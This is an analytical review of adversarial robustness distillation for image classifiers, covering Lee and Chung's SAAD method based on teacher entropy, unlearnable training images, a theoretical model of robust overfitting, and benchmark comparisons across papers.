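However, the share depends on the student as well as the teacher, because the attacks are generated using a particular student. A more robust student is harder to fool, so the changes that fool it are more likely to affect the teacher too. When Lee and Chung kept the same teacher and varied the strength of the attack used in training, the share and the student's robustness rose together, with a correlation of 0.94. A low share could therefore be partly a result of the student's weakness rather than its cause.

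They also tested the two kinds of image separately. An RSLAD student trained on all the images for 90 epochs with the Bartoldson2024 teacher, and then continued on one of three sets:

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

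The student that continued training on less than a tenth of the images ended almost as robust as the student that used them all. It also avoided the overfitting that the non-transferable images caused. A comparison with a random set of 4,839 images would have shown whether this result depended on using transferable images or whether the student needed less training after epoch 90.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) later described the lack of transferable samples as a symptom and traced the failures to confident labels on training images that the student can't learn robustly.

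### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's entropy

Discarding most of the training set is wasteful, so Lee and Chung's method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but gives more weight to those that seem transferable. Checking the definition directly would require attacking the large teacher as well as the student. SAAD instead uses the entropy H of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image:

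SAAD loss = average over images of H( T(x′) ) · L(x′)

L is the loss of an existing method, by default AdaAD with IGDM. With ten classes, an image gets a weight of 0.14 if the teacher assigns 98% probability to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If the teacher assigns 50% instead, the weight is 1.79, almost 13 times as large.

Entropy is a rough substitute for transferability. If one picks a transferable and a non-transferable image at random, the transferable one has the higher entropy about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also derive a lower bound to motivate the choice. Subtracting the right side of the definition above from the left gives a score, and an image is transferable if its score is at least zero. The bound is

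score ≥ H( T(x′) ) + log m

where m is the smallest probability in T(x″). They acknowledge that the bound can be uninformative for confident teachers, but the problem is more general. With ten classes, H is at most log 10 and m is at most 1/10, so the right side is never above zero. The bound can guarantee that an image is transferable only in the trivial case where both outputs give every class the same probability. The case for the entropy weight therefore rests on experiments.

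SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, and it speeds up AdaAD's attack by treating the teacher as linear near each image. The attack then needs one backward pass through the teacher instead of ten. In Lee and Chung's test, SAAD completed 4.83 epochs per hour, compared with 1.23 for AdaAD and 10.93 for RSLAD. It used nearly as much memory as AdaAD and more than five times as much as RSLAD.

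The results below are for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Bartoldson2024 teacher (73.71% robust) | Gowal2021 teacher (63.38% robust) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 84.27 / 40.85 | 84.27 / 40.85 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70 / 46.46 | 82.70 / 46.46 |
| ARD | 84.63 / 41.66 | 84.39 / 40.79 |
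| RSLAD | 84.28 / 44.42 | 83.83 / 40.57 |
| AdaAD | 85.07 / 44.55 | 85.04 / 43.27 |
| IGDM | 84.75 / 44.94 | 85.67 / 44.76 |
| SAAD | 84.27 / 50.34 | 83.69 / 50.35 |
| SAAD-C | 85.54 / 50.14 | 86.39 / 49.72 |

With both teachers, all the older methods are less robust than TRADES. SAAD beats TRADES by almost 4 points and IGDM by more than 5. The pattern is similar for MobileNetV2. With the Bartoldson2024 teacher, SAAD reaches 49.88%, compared with 46.50% for TRADES and 43.57% for IGDM.

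Weight averaging accounts for a large part of SAAD's lead over IGDM. When Lee and Chung added it to the older methods with the Gowal2021 teacher, IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2. RSLAD rose by 6 points, to 46.60%. This fits the overfitting explanation, since weight averaging also reduces variance.

Adding the entropy weight to three simpler methods, ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD, with the same teacher also raised accuracy under the CW attack by 7 to 8 points each and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. When Lee and Chung used the teacher's entropy on the clean image instead of the attacked one, SAAD's AutoAttack accuracy was 2.2 to 2.5 points lower, so the teacher's response to the attack adds useful information.

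An untested alternative explanation is that the entropy weighting helps only by making the loss smaller. A confident teacher has low entropy on most images, so multiplying by entropy shrinks the whole loss relative to weight decay, the penalty on large network parameters. Giving every image the same weight, equal to the average entropy, would separate this effect from the benefit of favouring particular images.

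Under three attacks that use only the network's outputs, SAAD's student was 5.8 to 6.6 points more robust than IGDM's, about the same as its lead under AutoAttack. The gains therefore don't appear to come from gradient masking.

SAAD makes confident teachers usable, but their extra robustness still gives no advantage. Plain RSLAD with the Chen2021LTD teacher produced a student with 52.21% robust accuracy, almost 2 points more than SAAD achieved with a teacher that is 17 points more robust. Anyone free to choose a teacher would do better with the less confident one. But Lee and Chung point out that the teacher is often fixed in practice, and that it is rarely clear in advance whether it will be effective.

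### SAAD-C and clean accuracy

SAAD gives little weight to images on which the teacher is confident, although the teacher's labels for them are almost always correct. SAAD-C uses these images to improve clean accuracy by adding the term

β · ( 1 − H( T(x′) ) / log C ) · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x) )

for each image, where C is the number of classes. The teacher that is 98% sure gives the clean image a weight of 0.94β, and the one that is 50% sure gives it 0.22β. The student therefore learns robustness mainly from images where the teacher is unsure, and clean accuracy mainly from images where it is sure.

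With β = 0.2 and the Gowal2021 teacher, clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.6. That is a much better exchange than most two-teacher methods offer, and it needs only one teacher. But the method is very sensitive to β:

| β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAAD) | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| 0.1 | 85.49% | 50.14% |
| 0.2 | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| 0.25 | 87.93% | 47.02% |
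| 0.3 | 88.13% | 42.65% |
| 0.5 | 88.19% | 40.78% |

Raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers robustness by 7 points and raises clean accuracy by less than 2. At 0.5, the student is no more robust than a PGD-AT network. At 0.25, its clean accuracy and robustness are close to those of B-MTARD's ResNet-18 (88.20% and 47.44%), so SAAD-C's advantage over using two teachers may disappear when the goal is higher clean accuracy. This comparison is approximate because the teachers and training settings differ.

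### Harder datasets

Lee and Chung also tested CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using teachers from a paper that improved adversarial training with images from diffusion models. The teachers' AutoAttack accuracies are 42.66% and 31.30%. The students are a ResNet-18 and a close variant. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
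|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 56.17 / 18.66 | 45.71 / 10.91 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 53.37 / 22.32 | 42.06 / 13.33 |
| AKD | 58.22 / 20.61 | 54.48 / 17.73 |
| ARD | 58.13 / 20.84 | 55.69 / 19.90 |
| IAD | 57.59 / 21.00 | 53.75 / 20.56 |
| RSLAD | 56.68 / 22.66 | 53.18 / 21.42 |
| AdaAD | 58.57 / 23.15 | 57.26 / 22.11 |
| IGDM | 56.36 / 24.81 | 57.15 / 22.52 |
| SAAD | 59.11 / 27.58 | 57.16 / 23.42 |
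| SAAD-C | 59.57 / 27.21 | 57.33 / 22.69 |

Lee and Chung describe all the teachers in their main experiments as ineffective, but the Tiny-ImageNet results contradict this. On that dataset, every distillation method beats TRADES by more than 4 points under AutoAttack and more than 11 points on clean images. The six older methods average 20.7%, which is 7.4 points above TRADES, so this teacher is effective by the rule Lee and Chung used on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the six methods average 22.2%, almost the same as TRADES, so that teacher is neither effective nor ineffective.

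Weak baselines exaggerate the benefit on Tiny-ImageNet. *PeerAiD* reports 17.80% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PGD-AT ResNet-18 on that dataset, while Lee and Chung report 10.91%. Most of the methods still improve on the 17.80% baseline, but by a smaller margin. ARD gains 2 points and IGDM almost 5, while AKD gains nothing.

A strong teacher may help more on harder datasets because it is less confident in its predictions. The CIFAR-10 teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassifies 6% of clean test images, compared with 25% for the CIFAR-100 teacher and 35% for the Tiny-ImageNet teacher. SAAD's lead over IGDM shrinks in the same order, from 5.4 points to 2.8 and 0.9, which is consistent with there being fewer overconfident labels to correct. Measuring the entropy of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet teachers' predictions on attacked training images would test this directly.

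## Why confident teachers fail: images the student cannot learn

In Lee and Chung's earlier experiment, mixing true labels into an effective teacher's outputs made its students overfit, so confident labels can do harm even when they are right. Lee and Chung offer an explanation in a second paper, presented at ICML 2026. Some training images are too hard for a given student to classify correctly under attack. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student can match the teacher's label only by memorising accidental details, which attackers can later exploit. The student has little reason to memorise anything when the teacher is unsure.

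In their first experiment, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT and kept two checkpoints, one from the epoch with the best robust test accuracy (usually between 100 and 120) and one from the last of 200 epochs. They then used each checkpoint as the teacher for a new ResNet-18 trained with ARD. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in its student, while the last one made it worse. The teachers and students had the same architecture, so a gap in size can't explain the difference.

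### Finding the unlearnable images

To find the hard images, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six methods (PGD-AT, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers) with ten random seeds each. They took each network at its best epoch, before overfitting set in, and attacked it with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 training images. They call an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

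The table shows how many images each architecture always got wrong, first over all 60 networks and then over the ten runs of two of the methods.

| Architecture | All 60 networks | PGD-AT | ARD, Chen2021LTD teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

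The unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the training images for MobileNetV2 to 3% for the largest network. Lee and Chung conclude that these images are not simply corrupt, and that small networks can't represent the features needed to classify them robustly. (The figure of 1,559 also appears for the same architecture in their CIFAR-100 results, as does the matching count of learnable images, so one pair may be a copying error. The WideResNet-28-10 supports the same trend.)

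The last column weakens that conclusion. With the Chen2021LTD teacher, the most effective of those in the previous section, even the largest network always gets 9,682 images wrong, only 7% fewer than ResNet-18 does. The steep fall comes from methods with hard or confident labels. Getting training images right under attack doesn't show whether a large network trained that way has learned better features or had already memorised many of the images by its best epoch.

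The ResNet-18 counts also show how consistently each method trains its networks:

| Method | Wrong in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8,360 | 25,927 | 15,713 |
| TRADES | 10,217 | 26,903 | 12,880 |
| ARD, Chen2021LTD | 10,464 | 34,007 | 5,529 |
| ARD, Rebuffi2021 | 8,627 | 32,714 | 8,659 |
| ARD, Bartoldson2024 | 7,511 | 27,598 | 14,891 |
| ARD, Gowal2021 | 8,047 | 26,323 | 15,630 |

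Students of the two confident teachers, Bartoldson2024 and Gowal2021, disagree with one another on about 15,000 images, nearly as many as networks trained on hard labels. Students of the Chen2021LTD teacher disagree on about a third as many. These counts are better evidence that confident teachers produce inconsistent students than the adversarial variance in Lee and Chung's earlier paper. That variance could have been high simply because the students were confident, whereas the counts depend only on whether each answer is right.

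The harder datasets also contain unlearnable images. ResNet-18 has 6,867 on CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it has 25,391 among the 100,000 training images of Tiny-ImageNet. Lee and Chung compared 30 networks on Tiny-ImageNet instead of 60.

### Memorising the images

Networks eventually fit the unlearnable images. To test whether networks learn anything useful from them, Lee and Chung shuffled these images' labels and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT. Under attack, it still matched the shuffled labels on nearly 100% of those images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy dropped severely.

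The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore add almost nothing to robustness on new images, at least in PGD-AT. This is consistent with the network memorising those labels, though the test doesn't show that memorising them causes the overfitting.

Another test examined the effect of overfitting by comparing PGD-AT networks at their best and last epochs. Between the two, the networks gained robustness on 3.3% of the test images and lost it on 10.2%. At the last epoch, they still classified more than 95% of the images in the second group correctly when the images were unaltered. They had kept the features that identify the object, but the decision boundary had moved too close to the image.

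### A model with two features

Lee and Chung then built a mathematical model of this process. Suppose most cats are recognisable by their ears, and a few only by their posture. The student can detect ears but not posture. One teacher is unsure about the cats that only posture identifies, while the other recognises them confidently. Both teachers are robust, but the confident one is a bad match for this student.

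In the formal version, an image X consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. One patch contains the signal:

signal patch = α · y · u for a learnable image, or α · y · v for an unlearnable one

Here u and v are two perpendicular directions (the ears and the posture), and α is the strength of the signal. The other patches are random noise with standard deviation σ, perpendicular to both. The student is a two-layer network with m filters w₁ to w_m:

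f(X) = Σ_r Σ_p ⟨w_r, x_p⟩³, with ⟨w_r, v⟩ = 0 for every filter

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how strongly a filter responds to a patch. The sign of f(X) is the student's answer. The condition on the right prevents any filter from responding to v, so the student can't detect the posture no matter how long it trains.

Both teachers give the correct label a probability close to 1 on learnable images. On unlearnable images, the "good" teacher gives each label exactly 0.5, while the "bad" teacher again gives the correct label almost 1. Let q be the teacher's probability for the correct label on the clean image, and s the student's on the attacked image. The student's loss is

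− q · log s − (1 − q) · log(1 − s)

This is the loss of ARD and RSLAD for two classes, without their optional clean-image terms. Its gradient pushes the student's output towards the correct label with a force of q − s. At the start, the student's output is close to zero and s is about 0.5, so the force on an unlearnable image is about 0.5 with the bad teacher and zero with the good one. A hard label has q = 1, so it acts almost exactly like the bad teacher.

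### The two theorems

Lee and Chung prove one theorem about adversarial training and one about distillation. Each describes two opposite outcomes. They measure failure by the robust test error, the probability that an attacker can change the student's answer on a new learnable image:

robust test error = Pr[ min over δ of y · f(X + δ) < 0 ], where δ changes each value by at most ε

In every case, the student learns u with high probability. What differs is its response to the noise patches of its training images:

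| Training | Unlearnable images | Noise response | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Stays at its tiny initial size | Approaches 0 |
| Adversarial training | A few | Grows large on at least one of them | At least about 1/2 |
| Distillation, good teacher | A few | Stays at its tiny initial size | Approaches 0 |
| Distillation, bad teacher | A few | Grows large on at least one of them | At least about 1/2 |

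"Tiny" means at most about σ₀ · σ · √d, where σ₀ is the size of the student's random starting weights. "Large" means at least a constant, up to logarithmic factors. An error of 1/2 is no better than guessing between two classes. The student can therefore learn the right feature perfectly and still not be robust.

The proof follows the student through training:

1. The student learns u first. Every learnable image contains u, so their gradients add up, whereas each noise patch occurs in only one of the N training images. With learning rate η, learning u takes about 1/(η · α³ · σ₀) steps, and memorising a noise patch takes about N/(η · σ₀ · σ³ · d^(3/2)). The theory assumes a signal strong enough to make the first number smaller.
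2. The learnable images then stop mattering. Once the student recognises u, s is close to q on those images and the force q − s fades.
3. With hard labels or a bad teacher, the unlearnable images keep pushing. No filter can respond to v, so the student can raise s only by responding to those images' noise patches. The response grows in proportion to its own square, slowly at first and then very quickly.
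4. An attacker exploits the memorised noise. A filter now contains a rough copy of one noise patch. Changing each value of a new image by ε in the direction of that copy produces a response about ε/σ times as strong as the original patch did. The theory assumes that ε is much larger than σ, so this response overwhelms the one to u.

With a good teacher, the force on an unlearnable image is 0.5 − s, which starts near zero and pulls the student's output back if it drifts either way. Lee and Chung prove that this keeps the noise responses tiny only for a limited number of steps, but that limit comes well after the bad teacher's student has memorised its noise.

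### Assumptions behind the theorems

Several assumptions limit what the theorems say about real networks:

- There are only two classes. Each teacher is either almost certain or split exactly evenly.
- The student can't represent v because a constraint forbids it. The theorems don't derive this limit from the student's size.
- The error counts only learnable test images. On unlearnable ones the student fails whatever the teacher does.
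- The attack used in training can change only the signal patch, and only along its own direction. The attack used in testing can change everything.
- The number of unlearnable images is at most a small multiple of log d, whereas ResNet-18 has thousands on CIFAR-10.
- The dimension d must exceed roughly N². With 50,000 training images that would be 2.5 billion, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

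The restricted training attack matters most. Lee and Chung argue that if distillation fails even in this simple setting, the teacher's labels must be at fault. But a normal training attack could also exploit memorised noise, and the loss would then penalise the student for memorising it. Leaving out this penalty may make failure easier to prove. Real adversarial training has no such restriction and still overfits, so the mechanism remains plausible, but the theorems don't establish it for the methods in use.

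The explanation based on the student's limits also doesn't require the teacher to be more capable than the student. The proof uses only the bad teacher's probabilities, so the reason for its confidence doesn't matter. A teacher that had memorised the unlearnable images would do the same harm. This may have happened to the ResNet-18 whose teacher was the last checkpoint of a model with the same architecture.

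### Tests on artificial data and CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung simulated the model with 200 training examples (N) of four patches, each with 100 values (d). As the share of unlearnable examples rose, adversarial training and the bad teacher both produced students whose test accuracy collapsed despite 100% robust accuracy in training. The good teacher's student stayed robust throughout. The theorems don't strictly cover this simulation, since N² is 40,000 and d is only 100, so the pattern seems to extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

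They then built training sets from CIFAR-10's learnable images and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD-AT, or with the Gowal2021 teacher, overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images rose. With the Chen2021LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student did not fit the unlearnable images. This experiment is the most direct evidence that these images cause overfitting on real data, because it varies their number. It is weaker evidence about why the two teachers gave different results, because they differ in more than confidence.

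Changing the perturbation limit also changes the number of unlearnable images. Lee and Chung trained and tested ResNet-18 students at five limits:

| Limit | Unlearnable images | Robust accuracy, Chen2021LTD teacher | Robust accuracy, Gowal2021 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
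| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

When almost no images are unlearnable, the choice of teacher hardly matters. The gap between teachers grows to 13.6 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but doesn't widen further at 10/255. A smaller limit also makes the whole task easier, so having fewer unlearnable images may not be the only reason the gap shrinks.

### Five methods with two teachers

To check that the result doesn't depend on ARD, Lee and Chung trained students with five methods and two teachers on CIFAR-10. They measured each teacher's average entropy on unlearnable images under attack. The low-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal2021, averaged 0.059 out of a maximum of 2.303, which is close to complete certainty. The high-entropy teacher, the Chen2021LTD WideResNet-34-20, averaged 1.882, about the entropy of six or seven equally likely classes.

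The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training. The last two columns show the high-entropy teacher's lead under PGD-20, at the end and at each student's best epoch.

| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher | PGD-20 lead, end | PGD-20 lead, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 14.0 | 6.9 |
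| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 12.5 | 5.8 |

The high-entropy teacher's students are on average almost 10 points more robust than the other teacher's students, although the high-entropy teacher is 8.4 points less robust than the other teacher (57.71% against 66.10%). With the same teacher, the best and worst methods differ by only 4 to 5.5 points, so the choice of teacher matters more here than the choice of method.

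Late overfitting accounts for slightly more than half of the lead under PGD-20. Assuming that the reported drops also refer to PGD-20, RSLAD's student of the low-entropy teacher peaked at 47.68% and then lost 7.42 points, finishing at 40.26%. The other RSLAD student peaked at 54.61% and finished at 54.30%. The lead was therefore 6.9 points at the peak and 14.0 at the end, so keeping the best checkpoint avoids about half of the harm.

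The theory explains the late drop better than the gap that already exists at the peak. In the model, a student stopped after learning u but before memorising noise would be robust with either teacher, but in experiments the high-entropy teacher's students already lead by 5.8 points at the best epoch. Real students may start memorising some images while they are still learning from others, or soft labels may help in ways the model leaves out.

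Accuracy on the training images fits the theory well. At the end of training, students of the low-entropy teacher classified about 96% of these images correctly under attack. Students of the high-entropy teacher, which were more robust, had fitted less of the training set and classified 83% correctly.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung turn their explanation into a rule for choosing a teacher before distillation. Training 60 networks to find the unlearnable images would be too expensive, so the rule uses one:

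1. Train a network of the student's architecture with PGD-AT and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy.
2. Attack that network on every training image with ten-step PGD, and collect the images it gets wrong.
3. Run each candidate teacher on the attacked versions of these images and calculate the average entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

The rule was tested on 19 RobustBench teachers with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The correlation between a teacher's entropy and its student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the reference network was trained with PGD-AT or TRADES. The teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with the student's, but probably only weakly, since the paper elsewhere describes the two as uncorrelated. The relation was also weak among the 15 teachers in the earlier paper.

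The earlier measure, the share of transferable samples, predicted robustness about equally well. But its published values came from students already distilled from each teacher, whereas the new rule needs only one reference network for all candidate teachers.

The rule needs a minimum standard for teachers, because a network that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy and teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher. They also compared entropy with final accuracy, which includes the effects of overfitting late in training, so the correlation may be weaker if training stops early.

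It is also unclear whether the rule needs the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung compare the rule with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy, but not with the teacher's entropy on all training images or on a random sample. A teacher that is confident about the hardest images is probably confident about most of the others, so one of these simpler measures might work just as well.

The best teacher, the Chen2021LTD WideResNet-34-10, may also differ from the good teacher in the theory. Its average entropy on the unlearnable images is 1.906, but it was trained on softened labels, and a label that gives the true class 0.45 and each of the other nine about 0.06 has an entropy of 1.90. Its outputs may be almost as soft on easy images as on hard ones, while the theory's good teacher predicts every learnable image with certainty. If so, soft outputs on all images may be enough, and the teacher need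 not single out the images the student cannot learn.

### Other differences between the teachers

Public teachers differ in training data, method and size as well as in confidence. The Gowal2021 models used 100 million images from a diffusion model. Generated images alone don't make a teacher harmful, because Rebuffi2021 also used them, and its outputs have an entropy of 1.582 on the images ResNet-18 cannot learn, compared with 0.198 for the Gowal2021 WideResNet-28-10. Rebuffi2021's outputs may have stayed soft because it also trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and usually mixes their labels in the same proportion.

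Teacher size may also matter, since the larger teacher produced the less robust student in all three same-source pairs in the previous section. Lee and Chung do not establish why some highly robust networks become so confident.

Mixing true labels into one teacher's outputs removes these differences, but it makes the labels more confident on every image. A more precise test would mix in true labels only for the unlearnable images and compare the result with doing the same for an equal number of learnable ones. If the theory is right, changing the labels of the unlearnable images should cause much more overfitting.

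Neither of Lee and Chung's papers tests an obvious cure, which would be to raise a confident teacher's temperature. The student's temperature would have to stay at 1. If both networks use the same high temperature, as in ARD, the student matches the teacher exactly only when the gaps between its raw scores equal the teacher's, and it is then just as confident as the teacher at temperature 1. Lee and Chung's description of their experiments implies that they kept ARD's published temperature of 30. If they did, their result for the ARD student trained on the low-entropy teacher shows that raising both temperatures isn't enough.

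B-MTARD keeps the student's temperature at 1, but it softens an ordinary teacher's labels for clean images, so it doesn't show what would happen with a confident robust teacher.

The theory suggests that a higher temperature would limit memorisation without preventing it. Suppose it lowered the bad teacher's probability for the correct label from nearly 1 to 0.8 on every image. On an unlearnable image, the force q − s would fall to zero once s reached 0.8, but the student would still have to memorise some noise to get there. A single temperature also softens the labels of learnable images, whereas the theory's good teacher keeps those labels confident. The success of Chen2021LTD suggests that this may do little harm in practice.

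## How the reported gains compare

With a favourable teacher, the newest distillation methods make a ResNet-18 about 2.5 to 4 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than ARD does. RSLAD and AdaAD account for most of that improvement, and CGARD, IGDM and SAAD each improve on AdaAD by less than half a point. The choice of teacher affects the result more than twice as much as the choice of method. Training on extra images has made small networks more robust than distilling from any of these teachers has.

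### Methods with the same teacher

Three papers each compare several methods using one teacher and a ResNet-18 student. Zi and colleagues used the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. Li and colleagues reran all the methods they compared, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher trained by squeeze training (ST), a newer form of adversarial training. Lee and Chung used the LTD WideResNet-34-20, one of their three effective teachers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

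| Method | TRADES teacher | ST teacher | LTD teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 84.92 / 53.08 | 84.75 / 54.33 | 86.03 / 57.71 |
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 83.38 / 45.83 | 82.50 / 48.04 | 84.27 / 40.85 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 81.93 / 49.23 | 82.78 / 47.63 | 82.70 / 46.46 |
| ST, no teacher | – | 83.43 / 50.01 | – |
| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19 | 83.29 / 50.01 | 85.57 / 48.78 |
| IAD | 83.24 / 49.10 | 82.84 / 50.10 | 84.64 / 48.67 |
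| AKD | – | – | 84.51 / 49.03 |
| PeerAiD (trains its own peer) | – | 82.63 / 50.25 | – |
| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49 | 82.98 / 51.49 | 84.12 / 50.58 |
| AdaAD | – | 84.28 / 52.02 | 85.10 / 52.43 |
| IGDM | – | – | 85.31 / 52.55 |
| CGARD | – | 82.96 / 52.46 | – |
| SAAD | – | – | 85.78 / 52.69 |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Lee and Chung found a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points for RSLAD, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points (0.35 × √2). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for leads of about 1 point or more.

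RSLAD's lead over ARD passes that test in every column, at 2.3, 1.5 and 1.8 points. IAD is always within about 0.1 points of ARD. AdaAD leads RSLAD by 1.9 points with the LTD teacher but only 0.5 with the ST teacher. CGARD, IGDM and SAAD improve on AdaAD by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

SAAD also has the highest clean accuracy in its column, so its 3.9-point lead over ARD doesn't come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. CGARD leads ARD by 2.5 points, but its clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower.

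### MobileNetV2 and CIFAR-100

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with a smaller student and a harder dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 84.75 / 54.33 | 59.40 / 29.19 | 59.40 / 29.19 |
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 79.99 / 45.11 | 57.52 / 24.68 | 56.00 / 23.25 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 80.98 / 46.51 | 56.32 / 22.69 | 56.82 / 23.18 |
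| ST, no teacher | 80.05 / 47.12 | 55.75 / 26.04 | 54.53 / 24.64 |
| ARD | 81.80 / 48.67 | 58.44 / 26.42 | 57.25 / 26.02 |
| IAD | 81.44 / 48.06 | 57.82 / 26.80 | 57.41 / 26.36 |
| PeerAiD | 82.12 / 48.76 | 56.76 / 27.97 | 56.67 / 26.92 |
| RSLAD | 83.11 / 50.28 | 56.55 / 28.00 | 56.78 / 26.94 |
| AdaAD | 83.86 / 49.95 | 58.91 / 27.80 | 57.95 / 25.55 |
| CGARD | 82.19 / 50.86 | 56.93 / 28.49 | 56.79 / 27.66 |

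CGARD is the most robust in all three settings, as it was with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each lead is under 1 point, but four such leads are less likely to be due to chance than one.

AdaAD is less robust than RSLAD in all three, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Its advantage in clean accuracy is more dependable, at 0.8 to 2.4 points over RSLAD in all four settings.

Zi and colleagues tested the same combinations of student and dataset with their own teachers. Under AutoAttack, RSLAD beat ARD by 1.8 points with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, by 1.1 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and by 0.6 points with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. RSLAD's advantage with ResNet-18 is doubtful because ARD was 2.9 points more accurate on clean images.

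In the RSLAD paper, a MobileNetV2 distilled with RSLAD scored 83.40% on clean images and 50.17% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, which has about five times as many weights, scored 81.93% and 49.23%. A designer could therefore use the smaller network without losing accuracy on either measure.

### Why figures from different papers don't mix

Comparing results across columns of the first table can be misleading. In the PGD-AT row, AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 40.85% to 48.04%, even though the method, architecture, dataset and test are the same. RSLAD's 51.49% would be a gain of 10.6 points over the lowest of these baselines and 3.5 over the highest.

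Most of the difference comes from when training stops and which checkpoint the researchers test. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, PGD-AT scored 45.83% at the best checkpoint from 100 epochs of training but 40.99% at the last checkpoint from 300, so these choices alone changed the baseline by 4.8 points. Lee and Chung trained for 200 epochs and appear to report the last checkpoint, which would explain why their baseline is so low.

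The remaining 2.2-point gap between Zi and colleagues' best checkpoint and Li and colleagues' 48.04% probably comes from the training recipe. Weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and the rule for choosing a checkpoint can all affect robustness, and Li and colleagues do not give these settings for PGD-AT. Their result is high, but not far above the 46.6% to 47.0% that Zou, Zhu, Jung and Maroto, each with colleagues, measured for the same baseline.

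TRADES's results vary less than PGD-AT's, from 46.46% to 49.23%, but which baseline is stronger still depends on the paper. TRADES beats PGD-AT by 3.4 points in Zi and colleagues' experiments and by 5.6 in Lee and Chung's, but is 0.4 points worse in Li and colleagues'. If a paper reports its gain only over PGD-AT, most of that gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

Versions of the same distillation method also differ between papers. Zi and colleagues included a clean-image term in RSLAD's outer loss, but Lee and Chung list the loss without it, and Huang and colleagues dropped it too.

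Few of the papers measure how much their results vary by chance. Lee and Chung average their main results over three random seeds, but don't say that they did so for the LTD teacher. Al-Najjar and colleagues also use three runs, and Maroto and colleagues use four. Neither Zi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues mention repeated runs.

### How much of the teacher's advantage reaches the student

One way to judge distillation is to ask how far it moves a small network towards its teacher. TRADES gives a starting point for what the small network can do alone:

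share of gap closed = (distilled student − TRADES student) / (teacher − TRADES student)

The figures below are AutoAttack accuracies for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. In each row, the TRADES baseline and the distilled student come from the same paper.

| Method and teacher | TRADES student | Distilled student | Teacher | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, TRADES WideResNet-34-10 | 49.23% | 51.49% | 53.08% | 2.3 | 59% |
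| CGARD, ST WideResNet-34-10 | 47.63% | 52.46% | 54.33% | 4.8 | 72% |
| SAAD, LTD WideResNet-34-20 | 46.46% | 52.69% | 57.71% | 6.2 | 55% |
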